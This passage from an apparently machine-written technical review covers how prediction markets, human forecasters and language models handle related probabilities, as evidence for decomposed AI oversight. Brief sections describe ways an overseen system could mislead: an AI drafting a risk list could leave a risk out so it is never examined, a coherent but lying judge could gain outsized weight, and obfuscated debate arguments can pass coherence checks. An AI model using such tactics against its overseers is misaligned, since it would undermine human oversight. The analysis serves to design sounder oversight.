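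The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a *black box*, which the checker can learn about only by asking questions. Some famous results on interactive proofs overcome similar limits by using the internal structure of the computation under review. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, because that would require something like reading the code that produces it. They see more hope in using the challenger's ability to solve problems, which their protocol ignores. This is close to what Barnes wanted, a protocol that recognizes when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw. The lower bound doesn't seem to rule that out, since it assumes the checker can learn about the end points only from the human and a prover who may lie.

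Fragile arguments may also need a different kind of check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that claims might divide into those that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, such as most scientific findings. Debaters could then prove the first kind in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and debate only the second. For example, Lean might suit a claim that a program meets its specification, but debaters would still have to argue about whether the specification is what users need.

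## Prediction markets that price related claims

Debate protocols have little practical record so far, but prediction markets have dealt with linked probabilities for many years. During the Republican primaries of 2011–2012, the Irish market Intrade sold tickets on "Mitt Romney to win Iowa" and on "Romney to sweep the first five primaries", which required winning Iowa. Intrade ran the two markets separately, so the price of the sweep could rise above the price of Iowa alone. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) describes this separation as standard practice "from Wall Street to Las Vegas". Traders are left to find the contradictions, and they can profit from doing so as well as from knowing something about Romney.

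A market maker with a full joint distribution would rule out such contradictions, but its prices are #P-hard to compute. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that require less computation.

### Tournaments and other trees

A knockout tournament with 64 teams has 63 games, so it has 2^63 possible sets of results, or about nine billion billion. But if traders bet only on how far each team will get, a computer can price every bet exactly with a few hundred sums.

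Suppose team A plays B, C plays D, and the winners meet in the final. Each of the eight possible sets of results starts with a weight of 1. Bets on A to reach the final have multiplied the weight of every set in which A does so by 4, and bets on A to win the title have multiplied the weight of every set in which A wins it by another 3. The program works up from the first round. A has a weight of 4 and B has 1 in the first semifinal, and C and D have 1 each in the second. A team's weight as champion is its own semifinal weight times the total weight of the other semifinal, with an extra factor of 3 for A. This gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 for A, 1 × 2 = 2 for B, and 1 × 5 = 5 each for C and D. The total is 36, so a ticket on A to win the title costs 24/36, or two thirds. With 64 teams and six rounds, the program needs only 384 weights, one for each team in each round.

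The shortcut works because only the winner of each half of the draw matters to the final. It fails for a bet that A will win more games than C, because that bet links the two halves directly. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues note in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) that the fast tournament designs cannot handle such comparisons. In Predictalot, a play-money market that Yahoo ran on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, comparisons made up 12% of the bets.

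A market maker can use the same approach with any Bayesian network that is close enough to a tree. Its prices are then fully coherent, but the operator must decide in advance which claims depend on which, and traders can create new dependencies. Suppose the network treats A and B as independent and all four atoms have a weight of 1. A trader then buys enough tickets on "A and B" to quadruple that atom's weight. A and B now each have a probability of 5/7, so a network without an arrow between them would price "A and B" at 25/49, or about 0.51. The correct price is 4/7, or about 0.57. The operator can refuse the bet, accept the error or add an arrow, but each added arrow makes the network less like a tree.

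Yahoo instead estimated Predictalot's prices from random samples of possible results. According to Dudík and colleagues, the game attracted thousands of fans, but unstable prices made it less pleasant to use. Kroer and colleagues add that the program drew new samples when it carried out a trade, so some people paid a price quite different from the one they had seen.

### Separate markets joined by constraints

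Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock designed a market maker that lets traders bet on any combination of states in a US presidential election. It runs a small LMSR for each group of tickets, such as the four possible results for a pair of states, and creates a group only when someone asks for it. Pricing is fast because each group's prices depend only on its own sales. A second process checks for contradictions between groups. When it finds one, the market maker buys the tickets that are too cheap and sells those that are too expensive until the prices agree. It keeps the sure profit that a trader could otherwise have taken.

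The simplest constraints are local. The prices of "A and B" and "A but not B" must add up to the price of A, and a ticket that pays if several claims are all true can't cost more than a ticket on any one of them. Two other kinds of constraint limit the price of a ticket that pays if at least one of several claims is true.

Suppose traders are betting on faults in three software modules. For each module, a ticket that it is faulty costs 0.1, and for each pair, a ticket that both are faulty costs 0.05. The probability that at least one module is faulty must then lie between 0.15 and 0.20, as in the earlier example with the same numbers. A trader now raises the price of "at least one is faulty" to 0.25.

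The lower limit comes from a *clique constraint*, which adds the three single prices and subtracts all three pair prices, giving 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The upper limit comes from a *tree constraint*, which starts from the same sum but subtracts only enough pair prices to connect all the modules without forming a loop. Here that takes two of the three pairs, giving 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The new price exceeds this upper limit by 0.05.

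The market maker therefore buys one ticket on each module being faulty, for 0.3 in total. It sells one ticket each on the first and second both being faulty, the second and third both being faulty, and at least one module being faulty, for 0.35 in total. It collects a net 0.05 and can't lose. If only the first and third modules are faulty, it receives 2 and pays out 1, and in every other outcome it receives exactly what it pays out. Each trade also moves a price. If b is 100 in every group, the constraint holds once the market maker has traded about nine of each ticket, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.23.

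| Ticket | Price before | Market maker | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single module faulty | 0.1000 | buys | 0.1084 |
| First and second both faulty | 0.0500 | sells | 0.0459 |
| Second and third both faulty | 0.0500 | sells | 0.0459 |
| First and third both faulty | 0.0500 | does nothing | 0.0500 |
| At least one faulty | 0.2500 | sells | 0.2335 |

This step removes one contradiction but creates others. The four tickets for the first two modules now imply a probability of 0.096 that the first module is faulty, while that module's own ticket costs 0.108. The program has to go through the constraints repeatedly, and each correction spreads the trader's information a little further.

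With three modules, the program could check every constraint. But the number of clique constraints roughly doubles with each extra claim in a combination, so for larger combinations the program searches for the most violated constraint and adds only that one. It can find the tightest tree constraint quickly and exactly, but it uses an approximate search for large clique constraints.

These constraints can miss contradictions. The prices for the three auditors whose pairs each disagree with probability 0.9 satisfy every local constraint, and the other two kinds of constraint apply only to tickets that combine three or more claims. If nobody has asked for such a ticket, the market maker does not detect the contradiction. Once someone asks for a price on "at least one auditor rejects", the clique constraint requires it to be at least 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.35, which exposes the contradiction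 because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Dudík and colleagues tested the design on over 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people gave in a survey before the 2008 presidential election. They turned each estimate into a simulated trader with a fixed budget, who bought tickets until the price reached the estimate or the budget ran out. With ten states, few enough to run a full LMSR, the linked markets gave more accurate final prices than separate markets at all but the smallest budgets. The linked markets also had lower squared error than the full LMSR and roughly matched it on the logarithmic score.

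This last result is surprising because the LMSR's prices are always coherent, while the linked markets' prices sometimes aren't. Dudík and colleagues' explanation is that when a trader with a large budget pushes a price too far, the constraints in the linked markets pull it back towards the prices of related tickets, whereas in the LMSR it stays there until later traders correct it. The simulated traders each acted once and ignored the prices, so real traders might have corrected such mistakes faster.

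With all 50 states, a full LMSR was infeasible to compute, and the linked markets again beat separate ones. Adding the clique and tree constraints didn't always help, since on tickets for two states the local constraints did better alone.

### The 2012 election market

*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2013) describes the next test, which used real people. They played WiseQ, a play-money game that ran from 16 September 2012 until election day on 6 November. Players could bet on races for president, Congress and state governor, on monthly job figures, and on combinations such as one party winning both Ohio and Pennsylvania.

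Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 made a total of 3,137 trades. About a third of them bought at least one combination. They bought 514 different bets, 261 of which had only one buyer, so an exchange that only matched buyers with sellers would have worked poorly. By the end, the market contained 17,222 kinds of ticket and 20,983 constraints. The program wrote nearly all the constraints when it created the tickets. The search for violated constraints added only 261, 169 of them on election night, as results fixed prices at 0 or 1.

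The published prices allow a rough check of how well the linking worked. On 4 October, the morning after the first presidential debate, WiseQ gave Romney a 17% chance of becoming president, rising to 41% if he won Ohio and falling to a little under 10% if Barack Obama won it. These prices imply that Romney had about a 23% chance of winning Ohio, since 0.41 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77 ≈ 0.17. The corresponding prices for Florida and Virginia imply 44% and 39%. Adding the three chances gives Romney about 1.06 expected wins, close to the 1.07 implied by WiseQ's prices for how many of the three states each candidate would carry.

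Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ's accuracy with that of PredictWise, a forecast that combined polls, other betting markets and a statistical model. WiseQ was more accurate on the presidential race in individual states for most of the period, and slightly less accurate on Senate races. PredictWise gave no probabilities for pairs of states, so Dudík and colleagues derived them in two ways. One treated the states as independent, and the other assumed that a candidate never wins a state without also winning every safer one. WiseQ was more accurate than both, and its advantage was larger on pairs than on individual states.

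Trading may explain only part of these results. The starting prices for the presidential races were already very accurate. The designers had also set the starting prices for pairs of states between the values implied by independence and by the strongest possible correlation, which may explain some of the advantage on pairs. The starting prices for the Senate, House and governors' races were less accurate, and trading improved on them greatly.

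Dudík and colleagues then replayed the bets in linked and separate markets, each with its best settings. On the logarithmic score, linking helped in all three groups of bets. On squared error, it clearly helped only for the Senate, House and governors' races, and separate markets did slightly better on the presidential ones. Linking seems to have mattered most where people traded little and the starting prices were poor.

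### Projection with an integer-programming solver

Kroer and colleagues try to remove the contradictions that remain after constraints are applied. They describe the possible outcomes with an *integer program*, a set of linear conditions on variables that must each be 0 or 1. Three conditions are enough for the release example. "Both sound" can't exceed "login sound", it can't exceed "payment sound", and it must be at least their sum minus 1. Only the four atoms satisfy these conditions. Software can quickly find the best solution to many practical integer programs, though it may take exponential time in the worst case.

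The Frank-Wolfe algorithm uses this software to project prices onto the coherent set without listing every atom. It keeps a short list of atoms and considers only the prices that a joint distribution over those atoms can produce, choosing the ones closest to the stated prices. It then uses the solver to find the atom that should reduce this distance most, adds it to the list and repeats. The table shows the method applied to the reviewers' 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, using squared distance for simplicity.

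| Atoms on the list | Closest prices for login, payment, both | Squared distance | Next atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound, neither sound | 0.633, 0.633, 0.633 | 0.0867 | Only login sound |
| The same and only login sound | 0.800, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.0450 | Only payment sound |
| All four atoms | 0.767, 0.667, 0.433 | 0.0033 | None |

The last row is the squared-error repair from the release example. In this example the list ends up with every atom, but it grows by only one atom per round, so with many claims it can remain a tiny fraction of all the atoms. The algorithm also calculates an upper bound on its distance from the best answer. If a new bet arrives before the algorithm has finished, it moves the prices only when the move can't cost the market maker money.

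Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 of Predictalot's bets, about two thirds of the total, and allowed 30 minutes for each projection. No projection finished until 45 of the 63 games were over. Before then, the solver helped in a smaller way by identifying tickets that were already certain to win or lose and fixing their prices. Once projections began to finish, they improved the average logarithmic score over constraints alone by a median of 38% across all the questions in the market, and by a median of 9% for the bets people had bought.

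With 18 games left, however, the tournament had at most 2^18 (262,144) possible sets of results, few enough for a computer to list. The replay is good evidence that removing the remaining contradictions makes forecasts more accurate. It is much weaker evidence that projection works on sets of claims too large to list, though Kroer and colleagues used a standard workstation and expected more computing time to help.

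### Keeping only pairs

Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, simplify the joint distribution itself. A parlay is a bet that pays only if several claims all come true. Their market maker gives each atom x a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_i θ_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} W_ij x_i x_j),

where x_i is 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. The number θ_i makes claim i more or less likely, and W_ij makes claims i and j more or less likely to be true together. Twenty claims need 210 such numbers instead of over a million. After each trade, the program compares its price with the one the trade implies and adjusts the numbers to reduce the gap, which also changes the prices of related tickets.

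This design misses any dependence among claims that doesn't appear between pairs of them. Suppose A and B are the claims that two separate fair coins land heads, and C is the claim that the coins land differently. Any two of these claims are independent, so the model treats all three as independent and gives them a 1/8 chance of being true together. The model's prices would be coherent, but the 1/8 would be wrong because the three claims can't all be true.

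Exact pricing can be hard even when a market stores few numbers, because computing LMSR prices is #P-hard if traders can bet on pairs of claims. For large sets of claims, Rana and colleagues use an approximation called loopy belief propagation. At best, it ensures that prices for overlapping pairs imply the same probabilities for the claims they share. The three auditors' numbers also agree in this way but still contradict each other, so the approximate prices can be contradictory too, even though the underlying model is consistent.

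In simulations where traders bet on every possible combination of four to nine correlated claims, ParlayMarket lost less money than every alternative except one that knew the true joint distribution. But when traders bet only on single claims, it lost more than all the others, including a market maker that ignored correlation, because it had too little evidence to set the numbers for pairs of claims. An overseer who collects judgments only on single subclaims would probably have the same problem.

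Rana and colleagues also replayed 5,436 parlay trades on six basketball games from the American exchange Kalshi on 7 March 2026. If used only to quote parlays, their model would have made 3,973 of the sales and earned about $114,000. Selling all 5,436 parlays at the actual prices would have earned $244,000. The model's profits were steadier, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1.00 against 0.72. However, that ratio was calculated from only five hourly returns, and neither profit nor the Sharpe ratio shows whether the model's probabilities were more accurate.

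### Contradictions in live markets

Large live markets rarely use any of these designs. On Kalshi, a trader who wants a parlay asks dealers for a quote, and each dealer uses its own methods. Rana and colleagues collected 33 quotes for parlays that combined a basketball result with a tennis result. In 13 of them, the parlay cost more than its cheaper part, even though that part wins whenever the parlay does. In the worst case, the two parts cost 82 and 14 cents and the parlay cost 80. These appear to be dealers' selling prices, so nobody could make a sure profit by selling them the parlay at 80 cents. But a buyer would do far better to pay 14 cents for the cheaper part.

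Traders on Polymarket, another large exchange, have profited from prices that contradicted each other. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) examined trades in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025 and estimated these profits at about $40 million.

| Prices that did not fit together | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on the same question | $10.6 million |
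| All the possible outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
| Outcomes of two related events | $0.1 million |

The last row is the closest to decomposed oversight, and its figure may be small partly because related events were hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for logical links among 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections. The model classed 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers accepted only 13 after reading them. They counted only pairs in which a set of outcomes in one market had to match a set in the other, such as a party winning and the same party winning by some margin. Markets on a swing state and on the presidency did not qualify, although their prices also limit each other. The opportunities for profit they found mostly came when little money was in the market, and the maximum profit averaged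 around $100.

The $40 million estimate also depends on what counts as arbitrage. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 for the same period. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each person's trades within about an hour and let traders skip unlikely outcomes, so their total may include people who bought different outcomes at different times and took a risk in between. Gebele and colleagues required a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or a purchase followed within about ten seconds by a conversion that locked in the gain.

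They also left out "yes" and "no" on the same question, because Polymarket treats these as two views of one list of orders. When they rebuilt both views from a week of exchange data from May 2026, the two matched except for 20 isolated errors in the feed. This casts some doubt on the first row of the table, though the data come from a later period.

Gebele and colleagues also have evidence on why some contradictions last. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. A "no" ticket on A and a "no" ticket on B together pay $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C happens. One dollar plus a "yes" ticket on C is worth the same in each case. Polymarket lets traders immediately swap the two "no" tickets for the dollar and the "yes" ticket, but not the reverse. A trader who finds the "yes" tickets too cheap usually has to buy one for every outcome and wait for the event to resolve.

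In order data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of inconsistent prices on the side without a swap, and only 36 on the side with one. Of the 624 episodes they timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. The delay in getting paid is a plausible reason for the gap between the two sides, because the same logic links the prices in both directions. But the data are observational, and other differences between the sides may also have contributed.

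### When no answer arrives

Many subquestions in oversight never get a verified answer, which is worse than a delay. None of these papers is about oversight, so applying their results to it is inference. The swap on Polymarket shows that an operator can reward someone for removing a contradiction before anyone knows the outcome. An overseer could likewise pay a reviewer immediately for pointing out that 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 can't all be right, but would still not know which number to change. In a market, traders who move the wrong price lose money when the contract resolves, so over time the better-informed traders have more to bet with. A reviewer who is wrong loses nothing if the subquestion is never answered.

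The computation also became easier as questions resolved. Kroer and colleagues' projections finished only after most of the games were over, and WiseQ's search added most of its constraints on election night. When subquestions never resolve, the problem doesn't shrink in this way.

The operators of the election and basketball markets also knew exactly how their claims were related. In oversight, someone has to infer the relations from the claims' wording, as Saguillo and colleagues did, and a mistaken constraint can reduce accuracy. They mention a Polymarket event on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship in which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, although the rules allowed only one outcome to count as true. A program that forced the two prices to sum to at most 1 would have made at least one of them less accurate.

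The best settings for these designs also depend on the outcomes. In the 2012 election market, the best value of b, which controls how far a bet moves the prices, was about 3,000 for the presidential races and about 20 for the Senate, House and governors' races. Dudík and colleagues could find these values only by replaying the bets after the election. An overseer must similarly choose how far one reviewer's answer should move the others, often without any outcomes to check that choice against.

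## Experiments with human judges

A market maker keeps its prices coherent whatever the traders believe. An overseer who questions people directly has to start from the probabilities they give, which depend on how the question is divided.

### A longer list raises the total

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate the share of failures each branch caused. People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". For a second group, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, which the first group had given a combined 39%. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about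 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People also attributed a larger total share of failures to the same problems when the tree split them into two branches.

The missing branches are probably the greater danger in oversight. Reviewers who assess a list of risks may treat it as nearly complete, so a system that drafts the list could keep a risk from being examined by leaving it out.

Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Another experiment picked the category at random, in case people had assumed that a cause must be common if a researcher named it. Each person took the last digit of their phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates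 for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Spelling out the parts of a description usually increases its support. Suppose exactly one of three modules caused a crash, and each module has a support of 2 when named. "One of the other two" should have a support of 4, but it has only 3 because the judge does not think of everything it covers. Each module therefore gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and the three probabilities add up to 1.2.

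The same judge gives 0.4 to "the login module caused it" and 0.6 to "something else did", so an overseer who only checks that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 would find nothing wrong. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed this pattern. Two-way judgments added up to 1, but judgments over finer splits added up to more than 1.

People judge a hypothesis less probable when the alternative is spelled out, so wording can move an answer in either direction. A developer who lists many ways a release could turn out fine may make failure seem less likely without giving any new evidence. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, so an overseer might do better to ask how many of a hundred similar releases would fail.

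### Contradictions from mental sampling

People also break the rule that a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. In the best-known example of this *conjunction fallacy*, people read a description of a woman named Linda that suggests she is a feminist. They often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

The fallacy also appears when people bet. *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* reports that Democrats tended to value a bet that Harris would win and the economy would improve more highly than a bet on either outcome alone. The bias was much weaker when the bet paired a Harris win with economic decline. A reviewer who wants a release to succeed might similarly overrate the chance of several good outcomes occurring together.

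Some of these contradictions could come from noise in otherwise sensible reasoning. In one psychological model, the *Bayesian sampler*, a judge imagines a few cases and counts those in which the claim is true. Because a few cases are weak evidence, the judge then moves the estimate towards one half. For example, a judge who imagines eight cases might add one success and one failure to the count. If the claim is true in S of the eight cases, the judge reports (S + 1)/10, which averages 0.8p + 0.1 for a claim with probability p.

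This gives the same pattern as support theory. Average reports for a claim and its negation still add up to 1, but those for three equally likely causes of a crash are about 0.37 each, or 1.1 in total. The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy if combinations are harder to imagine. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.05 and its combination with another claim has a probability of 0.04. With eight imagined cases for the single claim and only four for the combination, the average reports are 0.14 for the single claim and about 0.19 for the combination.

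Asking more people would average out the random part of this error but not the shift towards one half, and merging judgments about different parts can magnify that shift. If ten independent modules are each sound with probability 0.99, all ten are sound with probability 0.90. A judge who follows the model reports 0.892 for each module on average, and multiplying ten such answers gives 0.32.

### Repairing a few answers at a time

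Such errors leave contradictions that an overseer can repair. In an early study, *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the probabilities of simple and combined weather events. No student's answers were coherent, but the researchers found coherent probabilities close to each student's estimates.

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, tested their method, which projects a panel's pooled answers, on 47 business students' forecasts about ten companies' shares in the third quarter of 2000. Each student judged ten elementary claims and 24 that joined two elementary claims with "and" or "or", sometimes with one of them negated. The program took hours to run because it used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the result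 worse.

Predd and colleagues reduced this to about ten seconds in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Their program groups each combined claim with its two elementary claims, repairs that group by squared-error projection, and carries the new numbers into the next group, so it never builds a joint distribution over all the claims. Because groups overlap, a later repair can disturb an earlier one, so the program goes through the list several times. On their data, the scores settled within ten passes.

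Suppose we add a search module to the release example. Reviewers assign a probability of 0.9 that search is sound and 0.5 that payment and search are both sound.

| Claim | Stated | After repairing login and payment | After repairing payment and search | Nearest coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login sound | 0.800 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| Payment sound | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
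| Login and payment sound | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.425 |
| Search sound | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.875 |
| Payment and search sound | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.525 |

One pass is enough here, because the second repair leaves the first group coherent. The result differs slightly from the nearest coherent answers, since repairing groups in turn satisfies every group but doesn't always find the nearest answers that do. Small groups can also miss contradictions like the three auditors'. Neither problem reduced accuracy much on the share forecasts. When the researchers repaired each student's answers separately, the average Brier score was 0.273 with small groups, 0.276 with simulated annealing and 0.272 with exact projection.

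Predd and colleagues then compared pooled repair with plain averaging on five sets of forecasts. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Subject | Judges | Original answers | Plain average | Pooled and repaired | Gain over plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 | 14% |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 3% |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 | 7% |
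| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 3% |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 6% |

These gains are less impressive than they look. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, and even the repaired share forecasts barely beat that. Some gain was also certain in advance, because pooled repair amounts to repairing the plain averages with more weight on claims that more people judged, and the dominance theorem guarantees that this lowers the total penalty whatever the outcomes. The experiments could only measure the size of the reduction.

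Predd and colleagues also calculated the average probability given to true claims minus the average given to false ones, which is a fairer test because the theorem doesn't cover it. Compared with plain averaging, pooled repair raised this difference from 0.064 to 0.114 for share prices and from 0.129 to 0.202 for the Houston questions. It produced smaller gains for the two basketball games and none for the economic indicators. In every set except share prices, repairing each judge's answers separately did better on this measure than pooling them.

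The share forecasts probably gained most because few people judged the same claim. Thirty elementary claims allow 2,610 combinations of the permitted kinds, and the students gave only 1,128 answers about combinations. The other sets had ten elementary claims and only 270 possible combinations. Plain averaging can't improve the estimate for a claim with one judge, but repair can still use answers to related claims. Decomposed oversight, with one reviewer per subquestion, is more like the share forecasts.

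Repair also works when judges skip questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* addresses this case. A skipped question adds nothing to the distance the program minimizes.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

Pooled repair counts every judge equally, but some judges contradict themselves more than others. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used this as a sign of how far to trust them. One of their rules gives a judge the weight

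e^(−βι),

where ι is the distance between the judge's answers and the nearest coherent ones, and β sets how harshly the rule treats incoherence. A judge who alone gave 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 in the release example would have ι = 0.058. With β = 10, this judge would get 56% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

The data came from about 16,000 people who gave nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting the judges made the forecasts significantly more accurate than unweighted repair did, and took about as long to run. This gain came on top of the gain from coherence alone, since the unweighted forecasts had also been repaired.

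*Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* suggests that large crowds forecast that election well because their partisan biases balanced out. In a survey of more than 19,000 people, partisans overrated their own candidate, but the group's forecasts beat both Intrade and the polling site FiveThirtyEight. An overseer can't rely on biases balancing out if all the reviewers lean the same way.

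The clearest experiment on weighting is by Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked 58 psychology students to judge four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students judged one statement from every topic before starting on the second statements, and 28 judged all four statements on a topic together. Across two studies, adjusting the answers to make them coherent and weighting them by their original coherence improved accuracy by up to 30% over plain averaging.

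The extra statements also helped with judges who say 0.5 when they mean "I don't know". Giving 0.5 to both a claim and its negation is coherent, but giving 0.5 to each of "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "one of the two" is not. Squared-error repair changes these answers to 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and weighting then reduces the judge's influence.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the students' answers by drawing 1,000 series of simulated groups of up to 100 judges. They repaired everyone's answers first to isolate the effect of weighting. Weighting then reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. The largest reduction came from a rule that ranks judges by coherence and gives lower ranks so little weight that only the most coherent judges on each topic have much influence.

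Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart, beating equal weighting in more than 82% of groups of two and in every group of 11. When students answered the statements together, weighting won in 59% of groups of two, and groups needed 27 members before it always helped. Collins and colleagues explain that students who know the answer stay coherent without trying, while those who are guessing forget what they said earlier. When the statements appear together, guessers can make their answers consistent.

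Weighting judges by their coherence on *other* topics helped much less, giving small gains when the statements were far apart and almost none when they were together. So coherence seems to have reflected knowledge of a particular topic rather than good judgment in general, and an overseer would have to measure it separately for each topic.

Collins and colleagues also reanalysed a task in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from given statistics. Bayes's theorem determined the right answer in that task, so coherent reasoning led directly to accuracy. Most questions about a software release are more like the moon landing question, because a reviewer can't work out whether a module is sound from the rules of probability alone.

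### Judges with nothing to gain from lying

None of these forecasting studies included a judge who was trying to mislead the group. Coherence weighting would make it easy for such a judge to gain influence, because a confident lie can be perfectly coherent. Suppose five honest judges each have ι = 0.058 and a sixth gives false but perfectly coherent answers. With equal weights, the sixth judge has 17% of the influence. This share rises to 26% with β = 10 and 98% with β = 100.

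Honest mistakes can do similar damage. Collins and colleagues found that harsher weighting improved average accuracy but was slightly less likely to beat equal weighting in a given simulated group. They attribute this to the occasional judge who is coherent and certain but wrong.

The questions also had answers that the researchers could look up, such as share prices, basketball results and historical facts. The weighting rules are attractive for oversight because they don't need those answers, but choosing a good β does require them. An overseer whose subquestions never resolve would have to use a β chosen on easier questions, without knowing whether it suits the harder ones.

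A more basic difficulty is that each reviewer in oversight usually answers only one subquestion. A single answer is trivially coherent, so the weighting rules cannot distinguish between reviewers. The overseer would have to ask each reviewer a few extra questions about overlapping claims, preferably far apart. This might catch a reviewer who is guessing, but it would do little against the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano's human debaters produced, because the steps of such arguments can all have coherent probabilities.

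## Experiments with language models answering related questions

Asking extra questions takes little time or money when the reviewers are language models. An overseer can ask the same model hundreds of related questions, each in a new session with no record of the others, and compare the answers. Since every session uses the same model, one might expect the answers to be coherent.

Early tests found that language models often gave incoherent answers to related questions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of A, plus that of B without A, minus that of "A or B". The models' sums differed from zero in the same pattern as people's, which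 the Bayesian sampler predicts. In the earlier example with eight imagined cases, the sampler adds 0.1 to every answer, so a sum with two added answers and one subtracted answer comes to 0.1. Larger models came closer to zero, but none reached it. All four models are now long out of date, and two studies from autumn 2026 describe newer ones more fully.

### Fourteen questions about one day's return

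Andrews and Sarkar showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a fall of any size". They asked each question in a separate session and required a probability to four decimal places. The sample covered 100 cases from late 2025, and the fifteen models gave 365,100 answers across all the experiments.

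In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "one or the other". The first two add up to 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains about 0.011 whatever the return turns out to be.

The average guaranteed profit per ticket ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By the dual described earlier, a profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 answers must change by about 0.2 to make them all coherent. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a profit of at least 0.01 in six of the 100 cases.

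The same models differed little in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The task probably explains much of this, because the next day's return is so hard to predict that skill has little effect on the score. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the data and always gave the bell-curve frequencies would score about 0.205 on average.

The more coherent models were usually more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Coherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in profit (the coherence measure) by more than sampling error could explain, but only 32 differed that clearly in Brier score (the accuracy measure).

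The two measures are linked partly by arithmetic, because repairing incoherent answers always lowers their total penalty. But the guaranteed reduction can be small. If repair must move one answer by 0.2, the total penalty is certain to fall by at least 0.04, or about 0.003 per question over 14 questions. That is less than a sixth of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores.

The correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a given model's contradictory answers are the wrong ones. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns. This would distort their accuracy scores but not the profit measure, because a model that had memorized every outcome would be perfectly coherent.

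### Linked questions and irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. The results may differ for other models, particularly since GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen.

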